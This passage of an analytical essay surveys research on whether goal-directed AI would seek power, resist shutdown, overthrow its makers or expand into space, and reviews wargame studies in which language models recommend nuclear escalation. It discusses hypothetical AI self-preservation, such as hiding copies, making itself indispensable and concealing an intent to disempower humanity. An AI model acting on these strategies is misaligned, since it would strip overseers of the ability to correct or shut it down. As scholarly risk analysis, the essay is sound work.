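Taking over a planet goes far beyond avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower other agents. They also acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about how an agent will behave under its actual rewards from how it would behave under rearranged ones. Tarsney adds that results that depend on substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give only limited support to a thesis as general as Bostrom's.

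### Agents that come out of training

An optimal policy is an idealisation, and no developer chooses an AI's goals at random. Two later papers bring the theorems closer to real training.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent is optimal. They instead require that someone can redirect the agent by changing its settings, such as the reward function used in training. If each setting that leads the agent to give up its options can be matched with at least n others that lead it to keep them, and these groups don't overlap, then the settings that keep options open outnumber the rest by at least n to one.

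Suppose the only outcomes in Pac-Man are death, a cherry and an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes, and only two make death the best, so an agent that maximises its score survives in the other four. An agent that picks an outcome at random, without maximising anything, also survives two times in three. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

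This suggests that the tendency should grow as training methods improve. Turner and Tadepalli's example is Montezuma's Revenge, a hard adventure game. Far more of its possible screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of scoring the final screen favour leaving. But DQN, an early deep-learning system for playing Atari games, explored too poorly to leave the room, whatever reward it was given. A stronger method called Go-Explore can find its way through the level, so changing the reward can change where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that a useful training method can produce agents for many different tasks, and that this flexibility also makes power-seeking more likely. They exclude agents whose interests match ours from this claim, and they are less worried if someone can redirect only an agent's immediate actions and not the outcomes it brings about.

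In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which goals an agent could have after training. They consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the training levels always had the coin at the end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

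Training puts no limit on the rewards of states that the agent never visited. Suppose the agent enters an entirely new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and one of the goals compatible with its training makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal that fits the training just as well but makes carrying on the better choice. If there are n such states, each shutdown-seeking goal has n counterparts that avoid shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a preference either way favour carrying on. With three such states, that is at least three quarters, as in the example with the rooms.

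Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, and that it learns it at random from those that fit its training. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the agent is patient, and nothing it saw in training is reachable from the new situation. The assumption about negative rewards matters because, in their model, shutdown gives a reward only once, while a state the agent can revisit gives one each time. If carrying on could bring repeated losses, shutdown might be better. The assumption of a random draw is harder to accept, because some goals are simpler or more natural for a network to learn than others. Developers can also include shutdown in training, and the rewards for it would then no longer be free to vary.

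It is also not obvious that a neural network learns a goal at all. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) count a system as having goals if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes. Some systems are designed to do this, with one component that predicts outcomes and another that scores them. It was an open question when they wrote whether networks without such components learn to do the same, though they saw evidence that the necessary elements can occur. They expect advanced systems trained with human feedback to learn goals that extend well beyond their training tasks. If those goals are misaligned, they expect the systems to acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown.

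Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the theorems on optimal and retargetable agents. In it, Turner predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and that unless the field changes course, there is about a 70 per cent chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years. These are personal forecasts. The theorems bear on the incentive, but they don't give the probability that anyone will build a system able to act on it.

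### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking to catastrophe

A forecast like Turner's needs premises about technology, economics and human responses as well as about incentives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spelled these out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The argument concerns systems with three properties, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And their plans rest on a reasonably accurate picture of what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

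1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

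Carlsmith gives each of his six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones, then multiplies the six to get the probability of the conclusion. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26 per cent. A person can therefore find every step likely and still think the catastrophe probably won't happen.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Power helps with so many objectives that it is hard to find a useful one it doesn't help with, and a system with a slightly wrong objective would have much the same reasons to seek power as one with a badly wrong objective. Carlsmith and Bailey give much the same answer to the objection that the urge for power is a product of evolution, which is that power is useful whatever an agent's origins. Carlsmith takes a different version of the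 objection more seriously. It holds that creatures evolved without anyone trying to keep them from seeking power, whereas AI developers can try to build systems that don't seek it, and may find this fairly easy.

Carlsmith's fifth premise requires much more than an incentive. A system may find a little extra influence useful but have no prospect of controlling everything. Tarsney argues that convergence results are more likely to predict what future agents do if those agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith's premise does not require a single system to gain control alone, since many systems could together produce the same result.

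None of Carlsmith's six premises is about space. Humanity could permanently lose its power to machines that never leave Earth, so someone could accept his argument and still expect to see no sign of AIs expanding through space.

### From power on one planet to expansion into space

Omohundro argues in one sentence that, since most resources are ultimately in space, systems will have a reason to explore it and to reach each region before anyone else does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include space travel in their model by letting the agent affect distant regions only after it has acquired and used certain resources. Once it reaches a region, the agent can arrange it as it prefers or use what it finds there for something else. This shows how to represent space travel, but whether a journey is worthwhile depends on the resources it would use and yield, which the model leaves open. The theorems about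 shutdown do not address this question.

The case for expansion without a natural stopping point is therefore informal. If a probe can build more probes from whatever it finds at its destination, the next launch needs nothing from home. Each launch then takes roughly the same resources and brings a similar return, so if the first was worth it, the next usually is too. Bostrom expects the growth rate to be uneven while the probes spread through nearby planetary systems, roughly proportional to time as they fill the disc of the Milky Way, and roughly proportional to the square of time at scales where galaxies are evenly spread. He expects growth to end only when the accelerating expansion of the universe has carried everything else out of reach.

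An agent will keep expanding only if more resources keep helping it achieve its goal. A robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible can always use another star, but one that wants to win a particular match has no obvious use for it. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips would go on acquiring resources only while this didn't mean giving up anything it valued, and sending interstellar probes would mean giving up something. Each new check on the paperclips is worth much less to it than the last, so even a weak competing concern might be enough to end the expansion. A satisficer would not need a competing concern to stop.

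The agent must also be patient enough to wait for the return from a single launch, but it need not care much about the distant future. An agent that discounts the future exponentially gives very little weight to resources it will gain in 100 million years, and the speed of light keeps its territory from growing fast enough to make up for the discounting. Bostrom points out that the agent discounts the resources spent on a launch 100 million years from now just as heavily as the return, so the comparison between them hardly changes. The agent can therefore still have reason to expand. If the return takes a century to arrive and the agent discounts by 1 per cent a year, the return has to be about 2.7 times the resources spent. At 10 per cent a year, it has to be nearly 40,000 times the resources spent. A whole planetary system might still be worth a small probe at that rate, but an agent that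 looks only a few years ahead would never launch one.

Finally, the agent must be indifferent to place, valuing a distant result as much as the same result at home. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, must value those around another star as much as those nearby. An agent that cares only about its own planet has less reason to collect material the farther away it is, since material from another star must travel light years before it is useful at home. And an agent that wants other worlds left untouched has a reason to stay away from them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, it cares about those regions, and it will leave them alone if that matters more to it than their resources.

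Even an agent with a suitable goal might hold back. Bostrom lists several reasons why a singleton, a single agent in full control of its world, might choose not to develop a technology, including a binding commitment not to and a fear that the technology would threaten its stability. Self-copying probes could plausibly pose such a threat, because a copy light years away is hard to supervise and could become a rival if its goals changed on the way. Omohundro's chess robot would have the same worry, since it can be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of anyone else's.

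## The case that goal-directed AI need not seek catastrophic power

An AI that distrusts its own distant copies might never leave its home planet but could still have taken that planet from its makers. Several philosophers doubt that most goal-directed systems would take over even one planet. They accept that power is useful but deny that we can infer much from this about what an AI will do. Thorstad makes the most systematic recent case for this view in a June 2026 paper.

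### From useful power to catastrophic power

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably do. Thorstad treats these as separate claims and adds a stronger one. Applied to power, they are:

1. Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
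3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

An agent may not pursue something useful if doing so would mean sacrificing its other goals. Thorstad, for example, won't rob a bank, even though the money would be useful to him. And even if many agents do pursue power, how much they will pursue is an open question. Thorstad hopes for a salary every month, few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity. Most people would expect to fail at that, but most would also find it unappealing.

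The example is a good reason not to infer catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone. But it describes a person with ordinary scruples, and people who worry about AI expect it to lack such scruples. So how well the example applies to an AI depends a lot on how badly misaligned that AI would be.

A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad argues that a dangerous system would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that the amount it could achieve would outweigh that loss.

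Training does sometimes produce the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a similar mistake in a superintelligence. Someone asks it to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials.

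Thorstad replies that many of the real examples come from very simple systems, and that we can't assume a superintelligence would interpret instructions as crudely. Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. Its answer was no, because the aim was to save lives. Thorstad also expects broader training to leave fewer situations in which a goal can go wrong.

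The exchange with GPT-4o counts against the idea that an AI would do something monstrous because it misunderstood a request, but it shows little about what the AI would do if it understood. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, one of the hosts mentions the usual reply that getting AI to share our values is harder than getting it to understand them. Thorstad accepts that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have reason to hide it. Such a system would give the same answer about the tumours as a harmless one, so we can't use the answer to tell which we have.

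### Three objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, which might seem to avoid this dispute because they don't depend on any particular way for training to go wrong.

Thorstad raises an objection he calls "premise shifting": the theorems support the conclusion that an AI would resist shutdown, but this gives us no reason to think it would try to disempower humanity in the first place. Resistance to shutdown would matter a great deal if an AI was already trying to disempower humanity, because we couldn't simply turn it off. To get from shutdown resistance to disempowerment, Turner and colleagues rely on their conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their definition of power doesn't provide this step, because it measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever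 those are, and even an agent that wanted to save the whales would want power in that sense.

A defender of the theorems can answer that resisting shutdown already brings an AI into conflict with people, because it has a reason to take away their ability to reach the switch. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if AIs saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. But an AI might protect itself well enough by hiding copies or by making itself too useful to turn off, and either could be much less risky than fighting everyone. This advantage would shrink if the AI became strong enough to win easily.

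Thorstad's second objection, "threat durability", is that the danger in the theorems may be easy to remove. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave.

The example of the agent with two buttons shows how this changes the count. Originally, one button shut the agent down and the other led to three rooms, so a very patient agent chose shutdown one time in four. Suppose the first button instead leads to a Dreamland with nine states. The agent can now end up in any of twelve places, and it presses the first button whenever its favourite is one of the nine in Dreamland, which happens nine times in twelve. By the same reasoning that made most agents avoid shutdown, most agents would now choose to stay in Dreamland for ever.

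Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive answers. They can accept the result, in which case developers could remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it means the number of states in a model is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument for shutdown avoidance relies on that number.

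A defender could try to repair the argument by counting only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about. Dreamland would then count roughly once, and the chance of an agent choosing it would go back to about one in four. Most agents would still prefer the outside world because it contains a huge variety of outcomes. This repair is reasonable, but it requires an assumption about which differences agents care about, and the theorems were appealing because they seemed to need so few assumptions about goals. Dreamland may also be less harmless than it looks. A real one would run on a computer in the outside world, so an agent that wanted to stay in Dreamland for ever might first secure the computer's power supply.

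Thorstad's remaining objection is that rearranged rewards are "motivationally inert". An agent that prefers shutdown acts on that preference, even though most ways of rearranging its rewards would produce an agent that avoids shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced one of those other agents instead.

Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four actions make a crime the most attractive choice, yet Thorstad is no more likely to have become a criminal. Similarly, counting the terrible things an AI could do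 is little help in predicting whether its training will lead it to do them.

This is the most serious of the three objections, because it affects any argument that counts possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar count only the goals that fit an agent's training, but they still assume that the agent gets one at random. The comparison with Thorstad's upbringing also has a weakness, because we have long experience of how people acquire values and much less of how AI systems do. We therefore can't be nearly as confident that an AI's good behaviour isn't luck.

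### Two replies to Thorstad

Training could also produce power-seeking without any random draw. Developers train AI to succeed at difficult tasks. If information, money and computing power help with most of those tasks, training will tend to reward the habit of acquiring them. The agent that hoarded keys, for example, had learned to value a useful means, and it kept pursuing keys after it had more than enough.

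The same training can also discourage harmful ways of getting results. Developers can penalise an AI for taking access it doesn't need, at least when they notice. It is still fairly likely that competent systems will pursue some power, as competent people do. For this to lead to a catastrophe, training would also have to leave the AI with scruples too weak to restrain it, and the developers would have to miss the problem. That could happen, but we can't infer how often it would from the fact that power is useful.

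Another reply is that Thorstad demands too much by asking what a wide range of agents will do. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power. Suppose each of 100 powerful systems has an independent 1 per cent chance of seeking catastrophic power. Almost none will, but there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

The figure assumes that the systems are independent. If all 100 are copies of one model, they probably have the same goals, and the chance that any of them seeks power is closer to 1 per cent, though all of them might then seek it together. If they are different, one power-seeking system is enough for a catastrophe only if it can defeat or recruit people and perhaps 99 other systems.

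### What an agent with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and asks what this imaginary agent, called Sia, would probably do.

Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Gallow might benefit in many ways from being a billionaire but isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. People sometimes reply that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence, but a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about desires we are supposed to know nothing about. If all Sia wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

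In Gallow's model, every possible world (a complete way things could turn out) has a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Each number is random, independent of the others, and equally likely to fall above or below the same average by any given amount. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value. Gallow proves that in a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between seizing resources and leaving them alone.

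When there are more options, or several choices in a row, Gallow finds three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance, if the values assigned to outcomes follow a bell curve. The value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, and averages of random numbers tend to be middling, so a certain outcome is more often either the best option or the worst. The bias can be quite small. In one example, Sia chooses each of three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

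Sia also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can choose between prizes A and B, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that the best result involves keeping its desires.

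The last bias is towards actions that lead to more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for a different one tomorrow, and taking a prize ends the game, it will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to be the best of them. This bias can make Sia reckless. Gallow imagines that it can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so if Sia commits to a plan in advance, it will probably play.

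Gallow doesn't think any of these biases clearly favours exterminating humanity. An attack would leave a lot to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded. A world without people might offer fewer choices, since other agents keep confronting us with decisions. People might threaten some of Sia's desires and help with others. An action can also remain unlikely even when a bias makes it more likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

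The even odds in a single choice are less reassuring than they look, because they leave out the later choices in which resources are mainly useful. The result also depends on the assumption that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much she values any other. An agent that wants paperclips will value a world with a million paperclips about the same whether or not it is raining in Paris, but Gallow's Sia might love one of those worlds and hate the other. If an agent's desires depend on every detail like this, it is hard to say what would generally be useful to it. The goals that people try to give AI are more like the paperclip goal, because they depend on only a few features of the world. Gallow's result is a good answer to people who argue from random desires, but it doesn't show that the goals AI systems actually acquire would be safe. Gallow recommends empirical work on what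 those goals are likely to be.

Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) questions whether rationality requires the convergent aims at all. Sharadin points out that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Bostrom's argument therefore requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and whether it does depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin argues that neither of the main types of account of promotion, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports Bostrom's conclusion. Even if this is right, an AI can act without having a reason in this sense. If it chooses plans by their expected score, it will gather resources whenever that raises the score.

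Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), object to goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does nothing irrational, because it then no longer needs to take the means to that goal. But an agent that could rationally drop its goals may still have no inclination to do so. Omohundro's chess robot would still keep its goal, because it wins more games that way.

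### When power is within reach

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and tries to work out which part of it is true. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney treats power as a range of options, but does not assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. Each option is a lottery that assigns a probability to each possible final outcome, and an agent becomes more powerful when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

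Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all such choices by power can reliably predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. The proof compares two kinds of influence, a veto and a boost. In a version with ten possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/12 each.

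Which is better depends on the agent. An easily pleased agent likes nine of the ten outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent likes only one. The table shows each agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| Agent | With a veto | With a boost | With full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 | 1 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 | 1 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, and the one that is hard to please prefers the boost. If we know only that an agent wants power, we can't predict which it will prefer.

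By contrast, no position is better than full control for either agent. Tarsney calls this absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and shows that near-absolute power is almost as attractive. But agents differ in how much they would risk for it. Suppose both agents have the boost and can gamble it on an attempt to gain full control, and failure means an outcome they dislike. The agent that is hard to please should try if its chance of success is above 25 per cent, while the other should try only if its chance is above about 92 per cent. If the second agent had the veto instead of the boost, it would have nothing to gain by trying.

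This exception covers the AI that Bostrom and Carlsmith are concerned with, which might be able to take control of the world. The thesis does make a prediction about such an AI. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

An AI could have a use for absolute power and still be unable to get it. Tarsney also considers a future like the present, in which many agents hold power, none can hope for complete control, and attempts to gain it are risky. In that future, the instrumental convergence thesis may be of little help in predicting what AI will do. The argument for catastrophe therefore relies heavily on a separate claim that one AI, or a group of cooperating AIs, could get far ahead of everyone else.

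Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would then have reason to disempower the rest. Tarsney's proofs also treat an agent's goals as unknown, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

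### Doubts about strong goal-directedness

Gallow's and Tarsney's results are about agents that always choose whatever has the highest expected value. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that advanced AI must choose this way. Grace calls a machine a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards some goal without consistently maximising anything. Perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system could do, so every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

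A thermostat is a very weak pseudo-agent. A much stronger pseudo-agent might keep a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Grace thinks many useful systems could be closer to the thermostat. For example, a household robot might follow a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy without searching for new ways to do it or trying to improve itself.

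Omohundro would expect a system with inconsistent preferences to correct them and so become more like a maximiser. Grace isn't sure the corrections would work. For example, someone might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If they notice a problem with oranges and pears and decide to value the two equally, their preferences will still be circular.

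Grace also argues that customers often won't want a maximiser. Employers tend to prefer people who predictably follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Grace mentioned an AI that makes appointments, which has to look at a calendar and call people but doesn't need to maximise anything. One of the hosts objected that systems with long-run goals should do best over time and eventually proliferate. Grace agreed that this happens to some extent but questioned how strong the effect is. Grace's example was cows, which are common because people like to eat them, even though long-term goals might also help an animal survive.

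Even a maximiser may not look far ahead. Grace points out that if you care most about winning your current timed chess game, you shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources for better chess in the future. People often have goals years away but rarely a hundred years away, so there may be little demand for AI with very distant goals.

Some of this case is now dated. In 2022 Grace described a possible future in which most economic demand was for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. By 2025 Tarsney was describing language agents, which work towards an objective set by a user. A language model makes a plan, and the system carries it out and adjusts it as results come in. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems because these can replace human labour.

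Demand for predictable systems may be strong for routine work but weaker where AI would be most valuable. A robot can tidy a house by following familiar routines, but to cure a disease nobody has cured, an AI has to find a new method, and the people who give it the task can't list in advance every method they would object to. Grace doesn't claim that these doubts make us safe, and in the interview recalled having put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19 per cent and thought the figure should perhaps be higher.

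### What follows for expansion

The visibility objection assumes that at least some surviving AIs would expand into space because more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. Thorstad and Gallow criticise this step from saying that something would be useful to an AI to saying that the AI would pursue it. An easily satisfied AI might have nearly everything it wanted once it controlled its own planet. If the critics are right, an AI could destroy its makers without being expansionist.

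But these arguments also weaken a common reason to expect an AI to destroy its civilisation. Many people think a goal-directed AI would destroy its makers because their power and resources would be useful to it, whatever its goal. Someone who rejects this reasoning as grounds for expecting an AI to expand across the galaxy can't rely on it to predict that the AI would destroy its makers.

An AI could still seek enough power to overthrow its makers without trying to expand into space. If its only goal was to avoid shutdown, for example, it might stop once nobody was left who could shut it down. For such AIs to be the Great Filter, though, nearly every civilisation would have to build one, and almost none could build an AI that tried to expand. Anyone who accepts the critics' arguments but still thinks AI commonly ends civilisations should therefore look mainly at ways it could do so without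 seeking power.

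## How AI could bring down a civilisation without wanting to

An AI with no interest in power could still help end a civilisation if people used it destructively or came to depend on it irreversibly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks such scenarios into steps: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and the survivors fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, because an AI that can cause serious harm may be unable to cause harm that reaches everyone and lasts.

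Most of the discussion is about a war that AI speeds up, a weapon that AI helps someone make, or a gradual transfer of control to many AI systems at once. All three can begin without an AI that has goals of its own, but it is less obvious that they can all end a civilisation without one.

### How AI could speed up a war

The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and picks out possible targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that American units used it to find targets 100 times faster. With it, twenty people could match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. This step doesn't require an AI with goals, because Maven sorts and labels data and officers decide what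 to attack.

When one side can act within minutes, the other has less time to check whether a warning is real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this pressure could lead states to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which works because each side expects the other to be able to retaliate. If a state can locate its opponent's nuclear weapons, or destroy them quickly with autonomous weapons, it has less to fear from striking first. Its opponent then has a reason to launch early, before it loses the ability to launch at all. Both dangers could arise from governments' goals, even if their AI has none.

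Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. So for now AI is more likely to advise on such a decision than to make it. Human control is a safeguard only if people are willing to reject the advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less often than a comparable sample of the public did.

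That is encouraging, but a voluntary survey of about 12 minutes is very different from a nuclear crisis. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate. A system that is nearly always right may therefore be especially dangerous when it is wrong. Ignoring the machine can also be deadly. In 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

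### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out how bad the advice would be by running wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran simulations in which a single language model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The model could choose among 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack. They tested five models, with ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios.

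All five models showed some escalation, even in a scenario that began without an attack. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used nuclear weapons in roughly one or two of every thousand actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions. Rivera and colleagues offered this as a proof of concept, and the models are now several generations old.

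In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer simulated crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then privately chose their actual move. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was also a small chance that an accident would replace a side's choice with something more aggressive, and only that side would know it was an accident.

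Every game included nuclear threats. Claude passed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Opponents reduced their aggression after only a quarter of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, however badly it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline, passing the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of them, compared with 100 per cent of games with one. Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one kind of time pressure and be dangerous under another.

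All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's game, and a model chose it only once, when Gemini did. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, once a final nuclear warning and once a wider nuclear campaign, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne built the accidents into the game, so their frequency is not evidence of how often real ones happen. But the two cases show how a series of deliberate threats can leave so little room for error that a single mistake is enough to cause all-out war.

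Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found considerably more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, about half of them on escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in between 8 and 22 per cent.

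Some of the difference from Payne's results probably comes from how the studies were designed. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision and always offered the option of not escalating. Payne's models faced the consequences of their earlier threats, and every game ended with a winner. A rate per answer also looks much lower than a rate per game. The highest rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found was 1.9 per cent. A model with that chance of recommending it at each of 15 independent decisions would have about a 25 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

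The models' advice was also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The advice also varied by country: on average, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may make strategic sense.

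The results in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) are harder to explain strategically. Nine models advised a country that could win a board-game-like contest with a nuclear strike, against an opponent that could not retaliate. Five recommended the strike in most runs, whatever the language. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a country that was already winning comfortably, it recommended a strike in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language the model had to reason in. The model recommended a strike in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent in Japanese.

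A system with a settled aim of its own shouldn't make a different decision about nuclear war because it is reasoning in a different language. These models took their aims from their instructions, and how readily they escalated depended on deadlines, wording and chance. That makes them unlikely to plot against humanity, but also unreliable as advisers in a crisis. None of the experiments involved real weapons or leaders who could overrule the model, so we can't use them to estimate how much AI would raise the risk of war.

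Even a large increase in that risk would not be enough to make war a late filter because, as with Garrett's war scenario, the war would have to happen to nearly every civilisation and leave nobody able to rebuild. AI can make a war more likely without making the weapons any more destructive. But a small risk becomes a large one if a civilisation faces it every year for centuries.

### A million people who could end the world

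The physician John Sotos has worked out how quickly such risks add up when many people can cause a catastrophe. The model in Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses just two numbers. E is the number of people or groups able to end their civilisation. P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether on purpose or by mistake. If they all act independently, the probability that the civilisation survives for y years is:

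C(y) = (1 − P)<sup>Ey</sup>

The median lifetime is the value of y at which C(y) equals one half. When P is small, it is about 0.7/(E × P), where 0.7 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2.

Sotos estimates that E is currently about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Biotechnology could make it far larger, because a pathogen spreads by itself and doesn't require heavy industry. In one eight-year period, more than 1.5 million names appeared on scientific articles about genetic techniques, about 180,000 of them on five or more. If a million people eventually had the means to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing it, the median lifetime of a civilisation would be about 700 years.

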